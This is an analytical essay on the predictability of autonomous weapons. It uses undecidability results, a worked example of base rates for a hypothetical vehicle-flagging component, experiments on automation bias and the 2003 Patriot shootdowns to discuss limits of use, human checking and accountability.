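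Samuel may well have been right about that without having answered Wiener. A programmer can specify every rule and still not know what will follow from them. In checkers, for example, anyone who could work out the program's moves during a game could copy them and play as well as the program does. A programmer who regularly loses to his own program evidently cannot work them out in time, even though he wrote the instructions.

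Samuel and Wiener also disagreed about blame, and Samuel never changed his mind. In comments to a mathematician two decades later, Samuel (1981) complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and said that people who shared Wiener's outlook were "flaying the computer for man's failings". He thought Wiener's fears had turned out to be largely unjustified. His point about responsibility deserves respect, since the law of armed conflict also addresses people and not machines. But a commander can be fully responsible for a weapon without knowing what it will do.

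### What Rice and Moore proved

*A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, cites this exchange and mathematical work by Rice and Moore as evidence that unpredictable systems are not new and that there have been formal proofs of limits on predicting them since the 1950s. Those proofs are easy to overinterpret.

The central result of *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) is that "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". Each class is a collection of sets of whole numbers, and the members of each set can be listed by a program. A class is "completely recursive", roughly, if a mechanical procedure can decide what belongs to it. Alex Sakharov's modern paraphrase, in an online mathematics encyclopedia, is that only trivial properties of programs are decidable. A property is trivial if every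 program has it or none does. "Properties" here must mean properties of what a program computes, because other properties, such as the number of lines in a program, are easy to decide.

Suppose someone had a checker that could always correctly determine, for any program, whether it will ever send a weapon the command to fire.

1. Take any program *P* that sends no commands.
2. Write a new program *Q*, which runs *P* to the end and then sends the command to fire.
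3. *Q* fires if *P* eventually finishes, and never fires if *P* runs for ever.
4. The checker's answer about *Q* therefore settles whether *P* finishes.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. A similar argument shows that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has any other given non-trivial property.

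No single method can predict what every program will do, but a particular program may be easy to predict, such as one that only compares a weight with a threshold. Engineers can also build checkers that sometimes return "don't know", and an army can refuse to buy any software that such a checker fails to clear. This policy would reject some harmless programs, which may be acceptable when buying weapons.

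The proof also relies on programs that may run forever with unlimited memory. A real computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. If it receives no new input, it repeats itself once it returns to an earlier state, so observing it for long enough could in principle answer every question about its behaviour. In practice, there can be too many states to observe, since even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

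Rice's problem does not arise for the vehicle component, because it performs a fixed number of calculations on each picture and then stops. Anyone can find out whether it flags a given picture by running it. Proving that it will never flag an ambulance is still impossible in practice, because there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible grey pictures of just 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, and nobody can define mathematically which of them show an ambulance.

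Moore's result concerns physical motion. In ordinary chaos, small measurement errors grow until a forecast is useless. If an error of one millimetre doubles every minute, it passes one metre after ten minutes and one kilometre after twenty. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten minutes. Still, someone who knew the starting position exactly could in theory calculate the motion however far ahead.

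Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, described a stronger kind of unpredictability. He showed that a particle moving in three dimensions under suitable forces can be equivalent to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so predicting where the particle eventually goes amounts to predicting what a program eventually does. Even if the starting point is known exactly, virtually any question about the particle's long-term behaviour is undecidable. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that physicists have since linked more physical systems to such unanswerable questions, and quoted David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute, who called the resulting limits "inviolable".

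Undecidability results concern the long run, and a mission may last only twenty minutes. *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (Wolfram, 1985) starts from the observation that one can always calculate a physical system's behaviour by simulating each step. For a fixed number of steps, the simulation ends and gives an answer, though the answer is useful only if the simulation runs faster than the real system, which was Wiener's point about time. Moore's construction also needs a particular arrangement of forces and unlimited precision in the particle's position, so it is no evidence that a given drone's long-run behaviour is undecidable.

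A simulation of a drone over a village would more likely fail for lack of input, since nobody can tell the program who is about to come round the corner. Rice's and Moore's results don't prevent engineers from estimating how often a given system fails under given conditions, or from limiting what it can do. Blanchard and colleagues treat predictability as a spectrum and note that a system's hardware and software confine it to a certain range of actions. The vehicle component, for example, can only flag a vehicle or not flag it, however oddly it behaves.

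### Whether the user must understand the weapon

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, thinks that users need more than a failure rate. Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) set out its position in the podcast *Predictability & understanding technology*. They say that a user who cannot sufficiently understand a system cannot sufficiently predict it, and so cannot make decent legal judgements about using it.

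Users of a weapon need a practical understanding of it. They should be able to say which external conditions will trigger it into applying force, but they need not read its code. Moyes pointed out that the three speakers were talking over an online platform whose inner workings none of them fully understood. He compared this requirement to European data-protection law, which in his account gives a person subject to an automated decision the right to a meaningful explanation of it. With a weapon, the user has to be able to give the explanation before the weapon applies force.

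His example was a weapon that has learned to recognise tanks. If nobody knows which features it uses to recognise them, the user can only say that it will attack things that look like tanks in some abstract way. He doubted that this explanation was meaningful, and thought such weapons might be unacceptable. A weapon that changes its own target profile after activation would fail outright, because nobody could describe the new profile beforehand.

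Minor and colleagues also made a moral argument. An armed force can always name somebody to take the blame, whether or not that person understood the weapon. Moyes found it hard to accept a bureaucracy that holds people accountable for effects they could not judge. He made an exception for mechanical faults. If the user had good reason to expect a bomb to work and it malfunctions, the inquiry turns to the manufacturer.

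Wood disputes that soldiers must understand how an autonomous weapon works to predict what it will do. Responding to the ICRC and the US Defense Department, which both list explainability among the things that matter in military AI, he argues that soldiers may be able to use a weapon responsibly if they can reliably predict how it will function where they plan to use it. They need to know when it will work and when it won't. Knowing why may help them learn this faster, but they do not need to be able to design or repair it. Explanations mainly serve the engineers who build a system or investigate its faults. Wood also sees a danger in explanations, because soldiers may think an explainable system is less prone to mistakes than it is.

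For most weapons now in service, the two positions hardly conflict. Wood's examples include missiles that home in on radar emissions and ship defences that react to speed and heading. Their users can state what triggers them, which is all that Article 36 asks users to know about the technology. Article 36 also asks them to know the place and time of use, which matters for weapons such as landmines. The disagreement concerns opaque systems, where Wood compares the soldier to the handler of a military animal, who learns what it will do without a full explanation of its behaviour. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because a software update can change a system's behaviour overnight, and soldiers may have only a week to get to know a system, while handlers have usually known their animals for longer. Wood's case is also philosophical, and only experiments can show whether soldiers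 can learn to predict an opaque system this well.

Recent experiments offer some support to both sides. In Schuff, Adel and Vu's study (2026), explanations of a text classifier's outputs changed how predictable it felt to people without making their predictions more accurate, which is close to the danger Wood had in mind. Zhou, Pacchiardi and others (2025) forecast language models' success from ratings of what each question requires, and showed that an account of what makes cases hard can improve prediction on unfamiliar material. Their method did not require looking inside the models, and the forecasts came from a trained program, not from a person under pressure. Neither study settles much about the vehicle component, but together they suggest that requests for "explainable" AI should distinguish an explanation of one output from an account of the conditions for success.

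Article 36's demand is more reasonable if read as a demand for such conditions than as one to see inside the network, and careful testing can meet a good part of it. After the right tests, a soldier could say that the vehicle component flags tanks on dry ground 95 times in 100, does much worse in snow, and has never been tested on tracked farm machinery. If the local farmers drive tracked tractors, the soldier has a good reason to leave the component switched off.

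## Predicting actions and effects in a particular place of use

Holland Michel uses the term operational predictability for the degree to which someone can anticipate a system's individual actions on a mission. It differs from technical predictability because a system can perform as well as it did in testing and still do things nobody foresaw, if nobody knew what it would encounter. For example, a soldier who leaves the vehicle component switched off because the local farmers drive tracked tractors is combining a test result with a fact about the farms that no test report could have supplied.

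His third sense of predictability is how far someone can anticipate the effects of using the system. It is close to outcome predictability, and he links it to the ICRC's concern with the consequences of an attack.

A user may be able to predict a system's effects but not its actions, or the reverse. Suppose an army connects the vehicle component to a loitering munition, which circles over an area and dives at a vehicle once the component has flagged it. Over a desert camp with 30 identical tanks and nobody else for miles, the user can't predict which tank the munition will hit, but the effect is much the same whichever it is. On a road with a single lorry, the user may be sure which vehicle the munition will attack but not know who is in the back, and so can't predict whom the attack will harm.

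### Exploring without a map

Some tasks rule out operational predictability from the start. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers article *Fully Autonomous Drone Helps Gold Miners* describes a drone that explores a gold mine under the Balkan Mountains without a prior map, a pilot or any communications, and returns after ten minutes with a 3D map of the cavity. The miners can predict that they will get a map and roughly when, but not whether the drone will turn left or right on the way. To predict its turns, they would need to know the shape of the cavity, which is what they send the drone to find out.

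The number of possible routes grows quickly with the number of forks. A tunnel system where every route passes 20 forks with two branches each has 2²⁰ routes, a little over a million. The engineers could remove the uncertainty by giving the drone a fixed list of moves, but then it would eventually hit a wall.

Much cheaper drones also plan their own way round obstacles, but according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exyn Brings Level 4 Autonomy to Drones*, a person still gives them an instruction such as "follow me" or "map this specific thing". Anyone who has heard the instruction knows a good deal about where the drone will go.

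None of this unpredictability comes from a fault. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decision-making, defines the "predictability problem" as the difficulty of anticipating how AI systems will behave after deployment, even when they function as designed. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) observes that people can often still predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps in between. That is enough for the miners, because a wrong turn in an empty cavity delays them by perhaps a minute, but it is not enough for a munition sent to destroy the vehicles in a district, where each step is an attack on a particular person.

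### What makes a mission hard to predict

According to the ICRC, a robotic system's predictability depends not only on its technical design but also on its surroundings, how it interacts with them and how complex its task is. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) also states that predictability is not a static quality.

A more complex task gives the system more options. The vehicle component has only two, but a munition that selects from 20 vehicles, eight directions of approach and 12 five-minute slots can carry out its order in 1,920 ways. All of them may be within its design, and an engineer could list them all without being able to predict which one the munition will use.

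Complex surroundings contain more things that can set the weapon off, and the status of these things can change without any visible sign. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the example of a house that stops being a military objective once enemy soldiers no longer use it. The house may look the same from the air after they stop using it, so a better camera would not help detect the change.

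A weapon's effects become harder to predict as more time passes after activation. If there is a 2% chance in any given minute that a civilian vehicle will enter an area that was empty when the user activated the weapon, the chance that at least one has entered is about 10% after five minutes and 70% after an hour. In a statement to the UN talks, the ICRC (2019) said that a variable environment and a long delay between activation and the use of force both raise the risk of unlawful attacks.

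Interpretations also differ on when an attack begins. Boulanin and colleagues hold that it begins when the user activates the weapon, since everyone in the area who fits its target profile is in danger from then on. On another reading, it begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. Under the first reading, the user must consider the weapon's whole period of operation before activating it, which seems right if they will have no later chance to do so.

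A larger search area can also make a weapon's effects harder to predict. A munition that searches within one kilometre of a point covers about 3 square kilometres, while one that searches within ten kilometres covers about 314. Mobility can make prediction harder even when the area is small. The crew of a fixed gun look at the same hillside every day and learn who crosses it, but that knowledge does not apply when a vehicle drives itself into the next valley.

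The enemy can also change the surroundings on purpose. Once its officers notice that every lorry they park in a certain wood gets hit, they will park somewhere else, perhaps in a town. They can do this without knowing anything about the software or trying to deceive it.

Other machines make a system's behaviour harder to predict. Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions, among a system's own parts or with other systems, can create feedback loops. For example, a reconnaissance drone might be programmed to stay at least 200 metres from any unknown aircraft, and an enemy drone to follow unknown aircraft at 150 metres. If they met, the first would flee and the second would pursue, and both might cross a border that neither army meant to cross, even though each drone was working as designed. To discover this beforehand, engineers on either side would have to test their drone against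 the other side's. The number of possible pairings rises steeply, from one for two machines to 4,950 for a hundred. Adding safeguards can also make a system more complex.

### The same component in two places

The vehicle component's results depend heavily on where it is used, even when nothing moves unexpectedly and nobody tries to deceive it. It flags 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. Suppose the army uses it first over a depot with 50 military and 50 civilian vehicles, then over a town with 10 military and 990 civilian vehicles, with the same error rates in both places. On average, the results are as follows.

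| | Depot | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 50 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicles | 50 | 990 |
| Correct flags | 47.5 | 9.5 |
| Wrong flags | 0.5 | 9.9 |
| Share of flags that are right | 99% | 49% |
| Share of all vehicles labelled correctly | 97% | 99% |

If the munition attacks a flagged vehicle, the chance that the vehicle is civilian is about 1% over the depot and 51% over the town. The component performs as the company promised in both places. By the crude measure of the share of vehicles labelled correctly, it does slightly better in the town, because nearly all the vehicles there are civilian and it doesn't flag 99% of those.

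The explanation lies in the mix of vehicles. With *M* military and *C* civilian vehicles,

$$\frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{wrong flags}} = \frac{0.95 \times M}{0.01 \times C} = 95 \times \frac{M}{C}$$

The factor of 95 is a property of the component, while *M*/*C* depends on the place of use. At the depot, *M*/*C* is 1, so there are 95 correct flags for each wrong one. In the town, *M*/*C* is about 1/99, so there is slightly less than one correct flag for each wrong one. The data sheet gives the factor of 95 but not *M*/*C*.

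A forecaster who estimates the probability that a flag is right, knowing only where it came from, has an expected squared penalty of about 0.01 at the depot and 0.25 in the town. Always saying 50% would also give a penalty of 0.25. So whether a flag is right is highly predictable at the depot but as unpredictable as a coin toss in the town, even though the component is the same.

The day's total number of wrong flags is easier to predict. If mistakes on different vehicles are independent, the chance of no wrong flags in the town is 0.99⁹⁹⁰, or about 1 in 21,000. The user can therefore be nearly certain that the component will flag some civilians, but cannot know which ones. Spazian and colleagues describe a related problem about responsibility. It may be impossible to hold people responsible for a technical failure that they could not specifically anticipate, yet the fact that all autonomous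 systems fail may itself be a reason to anticipate harm. In the town, the harm is foreseeable enough for the user to decide not to launch the munition.

The 49% figure also depends on the user knowing how many military vehicles there are. If the intelligence officer can say only that there are between five and 20 among the thousand, the share of correct flags could be from 32% to 66%. If the army unit drove out last night, the component will still produce about ten flags, none of them correct.

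In practice, error rates are also unlikely to stay constant. A town has awnings, narrow streets and delivery vans that the test pictures may have lacked, so distribution shift may add to the effect of the change in the mix. The calculation separates the two problems. Retesting in the town would reveal a higher error rate, but a user who looked only at error rates would miss the effect of the mix.

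To make 99% of the flags in the town correct, the company would need a better component, one that wrongly flags about 1 in 10,000 civilian vehicles instead of 1 in 100. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating that rate would require testing the component on around 30,000 civilian vehicles similar to those in the town without a single wrong flag.

### Limits on targets, time, place and surroundings

The army can instead change how and where it uses the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues recommend three types of control. The first limits the weapon's targets, tasks, operating time, area and effects, and includes ways to deactivate it. The second controls the surroundings, either by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping civilians out during the operation. The third is supervision by people who can intervene, and its value depends on how well they can check the machine's decisions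 under pressure.

These limits have different effects. In the town example, suppose the thousand vehicles pass at an even rate over ten hours and the army allows the munition to operate for only one hour. The expected number of wrong flags falls from 9.9 to about 1, but 51% of the flags are still wrong. A time limit reduces the number of errors the component makes, but it doesn't make any single flag more trustworthy. It also leaves less time for the user's information to become outdated.

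Keeping civilians away increases the share of flags that are correct. If the army closes the road and civilian traffic falls from 990 vehicles to 90, there are 9.5 correct flags and 0.9 wrong ones, so 91% are correct. This is a large gain, but about one flag in twelve still falls on a civilian, and the army can close a road only if it controls it.

Restricting the targets can help too. Suppose four of the ten military vehicles are tanks, and a version of the component that flags only tanks wrongly flags 0.1% of civilian vehicles. On average, it will make 3.8 correct flags and about one wrong one, so 79% will be right. But the munition will not attack the other six military vehicles. A smaller warhead doesn't affect which vehicle the munition attacks, but it makes it easier to foresee who else will be hurt.

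Gathering information about the place of use can also make effects more predictable. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists understanding the environment as one way to increase predictability, alongside understanding the weapon and controlling the context. Counting vehicles for a day before the attack could narrow the range of 32% to 66%, or lead the commander to call off the operation, even though it would not change the traffic in the town.

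Armed forces already accept limits like these. The ICRC cites a SIPRI count of 154 systems with autonomy in some part of targeting, of which 49 met its definition of an autonomous weapon. Most such weapons protect ships, bases or territory from incoming projectiles. They attack objects and vehicles, mainly in places with few civilians and for limited periods. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, published by the Washington think tank CNAS, assumes that an autonomous weapon can fight lawfully under most conditions, but concedes that this may depend heavily on the operating environment, the set of targets and the timeframe.

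Experts at the workshop behind the SIPRI and ICRC report disagreed about how far limits can go. Some thought that more sophisticated weapons would eventually need less control by their users. Others thought that the law requires people to judge each situation, whatever the technology can do. Both groups agreed on the three types of control as a minimum. The town example partly supports both views. A component with a hundredth of the present rate of wrong flags would make flags in the town as trustworthy as those at the depot, which favours the first group. But a correct flag on an army lorry outside a school still leaves open whether to attack it, and the user who activated the munition an hour earlier did not know about the school.

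The ICRC is more pessimistic in its statement to the UN talks. It accepts that limits make the consequences easier to foresee, but expects those limits to be enough on their own only "in the narrowest of circumstances", because most real battlefields are so unpredictable. It gives no figures for this judgement, which is as much about where future wars will take place as about weapons. The judgement is convincing for towns but may be too pessimistic for the open sea or an empty desert, where the argument is mostly about whether commanders would keep the weapon where they first agreed to use it.

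### The comparison with conventional weapons

An officer might object that this holds ordinary weapons to a lower standard. Shells scatter, bombs fail to explode, and a bus can turn into the street while a missile is in the air. Armies have never been certain of their weapons' effects, and Wallach himself noted that older, poorly maintained systems become less reliable.

The ICRC answers that the user of an autonomous weapon chooses only a general target profile, whereas a person who fires an ordinary weapon chooses the specific target, time and place, even if the weapon takes a while to arrive.

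The user of a munition that searches for targets has to check a much larger area than a gunner does, and for longer. Suppose half of a gun's shells land within 50 metres of the aim point. If the misses follow the usual bell-shaped pattern equally in all directions, 99.8% land within 150 metres. (Fragments fly further, but the gunner knows roughly how far.) The gunner has to know who is inside a circle of about 0.07 square kilometres at one time. The user of a munition that searches within ten kilometres has to know about an area more than 4,000 times as large, for as long as the munition is in the air. Both face uncertainty, but the gunner's is spread around a known point, and an observer with binoculars can remove much of it.

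Holland Michel made a stronger claim when UNIDIR released *Known Unknowns*, his later study of data problems. He said that all complex weapons fail, but that autonomous systems are unique because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" goes too far as a general rule, because the failures of a system that fails only in fog can be foreseen. The word fits better where the place of use differs from the test conditions in ways nobody has noticed.

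The ICRC's answer is sound about what the user knows, but a user can choose a target without knowing what it is. A pilot who bombs a building using an old map has chosen the target, time and place, but may still kill families who moved in last year. The answer also does not show that an autonomous weapon will do more harm. At the depot, 99% of the component's flags are correct. Shelling the same depot would be more predictable but worse, because the shells might hit the 50 civilian vehicles as readily as the 50 military ones.

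The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, which justifies asking more of the user beforehand. Spazian and colleagues suggest that a duty to understand and anticipate such systems may put a heavier burden of responsibility on people than conventional weapons do. How much heavier depends on the limits on when and where the system is used. A captain who switches on a missile defence for ten minutes in an empty stretch of sea does not choose the specific target but can probably foresee the effects better than a gunner who fires at a map reference in a village at night.

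## Predictability of people and AI working together

Before the munition attacks, an army can have a soldier check each of the component's flags on a screen and reject any that seem wrong. The outcome on the road then depends on the soldier as well as the software.

Taddeo and colleagues propose that governments regulate human-machine teams, meaning the people and the AI system that carry out a task together, and not only AI systems. The proposal follows from how they understand the question "what will an AI system do?", which they take to cover correct outcomes as well as mistakes. An outcome can follow logically from how a system works and still be unpredictable in their sense if nobody could foresee it when the system went into use.

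They expect such surprises for two reasons. First, designing, developing and deploying an AI system involves so much that nobody can account for every source of error or every behaviour that may emerge. Second, even an error-free system may produce "formally correct (but unwanted) outcomes" once in use. Suppose the component has its clearest view of the main road and steadily sends the soldier correct flags from there. After a few days the soldier stops glancing at the side streets, and the enemy starts using them. An engineer who tested the software alone would find nothing wrong, because the problem arises only once somebody is watching the screen. The argument shows that such surprises are possible, but not how common they are.

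The rules that Taddeo and colleagues propose include shared standards for who and what should make up a team, certificates for the predictability of AI systems, and audits of the whole team. They would base the risk assessment on ALARP, a British safety rule that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) similarly urges armed forces to shift their attention from the reliability of models to the "cognitive fit" between people and machines.

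The soldier's involvement makes it less clear who has to predict what. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* describes a NATO research group's view that people have meaningful control over an AI system only if they can predict its behaviour and effects, and can influence it in time. By that standard, the soldier has to predict what the component will do, but the officer who launches the munition also has to predict what the soldier will do.

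### A soldier who checks the flags

Suppose a soldier rejects 80% of the wrong flags when there is enough time, but only 30% under pressure (both rates are invented). The component produces 9.9 wrong flags a day over the town, so 2.0 would get through a careful check and 6.9 would get through a hurried one.

Soldiers can also reject correct flags. A soldier who distrusts the component and rejects 80% of all flags, right or wrong, also lets through only 2.0 wrong ones. In the table, the careful soldier and the hurried soldier each reject 10% of the correct flags, which is another invented figure.

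| | Wrong flags left | Correct flags left | Share of remaining flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 9.9 | 9.5 | 49% |
| Careful soldier | 2.0 | 8.6 | 81% |
| Hurried soldier | 6.9 | 8.6 | 55% |
| Distrustful soldier | 2.0 | 1.9 | 49% |

The careful soldier and the distrustful one would get the same rating under a rule that soldiers must catch 80% of wrong flags. But the distrustful soldier has only reduced the number of attacks, and could have done that by rejecting the same share of flags at random.

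The careful check makes it easier to predict whether a remaining flag is right, lowering the expected squared penalty for the best forecast from 0.25 to 0.15. With the hurried soldier, the penalty stays at about 0.25.

An officer who launches the munition with nobody checking can expect about ten wrong attacks in a day. With a soldier checking, an officer who does not know how busy the soldier will be can only predict an average of between two and seven. A human check can therefore make the munition safer but its results harder to predict. The check also does not help with the military vehicles that the component misses, about one every two days, because the component does not flag them for the soldier.

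The soldier's experience with the component also affects how often they check its flags. Over the depot, 95 of every 96 flags are right, so a soldier trained there learns that checking is mostly a waste of time. When the unit moves to the town, half the flags are wrong, but the soldier is still in the habit of rarely checking them.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more of these errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving a component can therefore help less than one would expect from its test results. If the company halved the rate of wrong flags, but the soldier relaxed and rejected 60% of them instead of 80%, 2.0 wrong flags a day would get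 through, the same as before.

### Experiments on following advice

People can also trust a machine too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a program's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even with evidence that the program does better. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* covers both too much and too little trust in one definition, describing people who become complacent, over-reliant or "unduly diffident" when faced with a reliable system.

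Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both tendencies with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aeroplane's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with partly hidden pictures and a time limit of ten or seven seconds. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training, and randomised whether the advice was right.

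Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own competence. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the two factual questions about AI correctly, so the group who knew most can't have included many experts.

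A short course on AI could turn a mildly sceptical soldier into an overconfident one, if the curve also describes how one person changes while learning. This is a guess, because the experiment compared different people and did not follow anyone over time, but an army planning a two-day course might want to check for this effect.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the AI's advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of cases and the others in 9.0%. Those percentages seem to include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the adjusted estimates are 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the others.

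Kahn and colleagues tentatively suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference. The study had no group of untrained cadets for comparison, so the difference could also come from the kind of person who gets into West Point. The cadets were already better at the task, with an average practice score of 77% against 52% for the public, when guessing would give 50%, but adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference. The two surveys were three years apart, and chatbots became common in that time. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

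The paper's other main result is less convincing. The paper counts a failure to switch to correct advice as algorithm aversion and finds it in about 45% of cases in both groups, far more often than automation bias. But the calculation for the public uses 1,592 rounds, about the number expected for *all* easy rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45% with AI advice ≈ 1,580). The count therefore seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice. They had nothing to change, so it would be odd to call them averse to algorithms. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

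Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the young people from the general public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded reasonably to what they had read, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A soldier who responds to test reports in the same way would trust the component's flags in the town because of its excellent results elsewhere.

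The design of the screen may matter as much as the training. In these experiments people gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas the soldier sees the flag first. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs against automation bias made users verify the output independently. An army could hide the flags until the soldier has marked the suspicious vehicles. Checking a thousand vehicles a day this way would take much longer, and the army probably bought the component to save the soldier that work.

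### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The experiments gave people a picture they could check, which air-defence crews often lack. The Patriot is one of several weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person pulling the trigger for each shot (ARI, *Hands on the Trigger*, 2026). During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and an American F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen in total.

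According to the British board of inquiry into the first case, the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew fired in what they believed was self-defence. The classification criteria were broad because they had to cover such missiles worldwide. The board also cited the aircraft's identification equipment, the battery's poor communications and the crew's training, which had focused more on generic threats than on false alarms. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later described the Patriot's operation as largely automatic and said that its operators had been trained to trust the software.

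The Tornado's track met the programmed criteria, so the classification was what Taddeo and colleagues call formally correct but unwanted. Tests against real missiles would not have revealed the problem. Friendly aircraft also vastly outnumbered Iraqi missiles, so even rare false alarms could make up a large share of all the alarms the Patriot crews saw, much as they could for the soldier over the town.

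*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes Army and Navy air-defence incidents among its three case studies of automation bias. In the strict sense, however, automation bias means following a machine further than the evidence justifies. A crew that sees a symbol on a screen, believes a missile is coming and can't reach anyone who knows better has little evidence to weigh against the machine. People can correct a machine only if they have information that it lacks or has misread, and time to use it. The crew's superiors had a good deal of control over how much information and time the crew had.

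Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argue that if standing orders require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, the resulting mistakes come from the people who wrote the orders, not from operator bias.

Telling every crew to doubt its machines might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have saved Iran Air Flight 655. The American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down the airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with a wrong one.

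### Feeling able to predict

Crews need to know when to trust a system, and they may be wrong about how well they know it. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of a decade of research on people working with AI, concludes that such teams depend partly on whether their interaction helps people form accurate expectations. Schuff and colleagues developed a questionnaire for measuring one side of this, how far a user *feels* able to predict a system. They call it perceived predictability and divide it into three parts:

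- The epistemic part is the feeling of having seen enough of the system. A soldier in the first week lacks it, however consistent the component is.
- The aleatory part is the feeling that the system behaves consistently. Someone with years of experience would still lack it if the component gave different answers for the same picture.
- The effective part is the overall feeling of knowing what the system will do next.

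The researchers first asked 40 online workers what it means to understand or predict an AI system. They then drew up 60 statements, had six experts rate them, and asked 25 more people to explain how they understood the wording. They kept six statements, two for each part, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." Users rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, and the average is the score.

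To validate the scale, the researchers showed 200 people examples from one of five fictional programs that sort coloured shapes into two classes. The programs differed in how random they were and how many examples people saw. The scores differed significantly for six of the ten possible pairs of programs, and the remaining pairs were ones where the researchers expected smaller differences. Scores on the three parts rose and fell almost together, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.90, so the scale mostly measures one feeling. (One of the "aleatory" statements is about knowing the reasons for the system's decisions, which doesn't obviously have much to do with randomness.)

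People noticed differences between the shape programs but missed the added randomness in the text classifier, which judged restaurant reviews. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people have their own opinion about whether a review is positive and mistake it for knowledge of the program. People have no such opinion about abstract shapes sorted into arbitrary classes.

If that is right, the vehicle component example resembles the restaurant review example. A soldier knows what a tank looks like and may assume that the component uses the same features to recognise one, when it has learned to use mud instead.

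People also felt better able to predict the program when it explained itself by highlighting words than when it showed the same information in a bar chart. Those who trusted the program more tended to predict it less accurately. The simple correlation between feeling able to predict the program and predicting it correctly was 0.05, close to zero. A modest link appeared only in a statistical model that also accounted for trust and other factors. An army therefore cannot use the questionnaire instead of testing whether its soldiers can predict the system, but using both would show who is overconfident.

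Misplaced confidence can be worse than ignorance. Suppose two soldiers over the town have to estimate the chance that a flag is right. One of them knows that she can't tell, and says 50%. The other learned the job at the depot and says 99%. The first has an expected squared penalty of 0.25. For the second it is

$$0.49 \times (0.99 - 1)^2 + 0.51 \times (0.99 - 0)^2 \approx 0.50$$

The soldier with more experience of the component makes forecasts that are twice as bad. The other soldier knows she is unsure, which also gives her a reason to ask for another picture or wait for the vehicle to turn. The more experienced soldier is confident, so she approves the attack and moves on to the next flag.

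### Who is at fault, and what testing would cost

A defence ministry might reasonably object that defining predictability for people and AI together makes it harder to hold anyone to account. After an attack on a civilian van, for example, the company can show that its component kept to the 1% error rate, the soldier can say that half a minute was too short, and the officer can say that the soldier had passed the course. A contract that covers only the component at least makes clear what the company has promised.

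Part of the answer is to measure the contributions separately. If *C* civilian vehicles pass, the component wrongly flags a share *f* of them, and the soldier rejects a share *r* of the wrong flags, then

$$\text{wrong attacks} = C \times f \times (1 - r) = 990 \times 0.01 \times 0.7 \approx 6.9$$

for the hurried soldier. The company answers for *f*, the officer who chose the town answers for *C*, and the army unit answers for *r*. This division is too neat, because *r* depends on the company's screen design, on how many flags arrive in an hour and, if Lyell and Coiera are right, on *f* itself. But it does give an investigator somewhere to start.

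*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the main risks of military AI lie in how people use it and over-rely on it. It dismisses as a myth the belief that they lie in the technology itself. In the town example, this is at most half right, because the component produces all 9.9 wrong flags before the soldier does anything.

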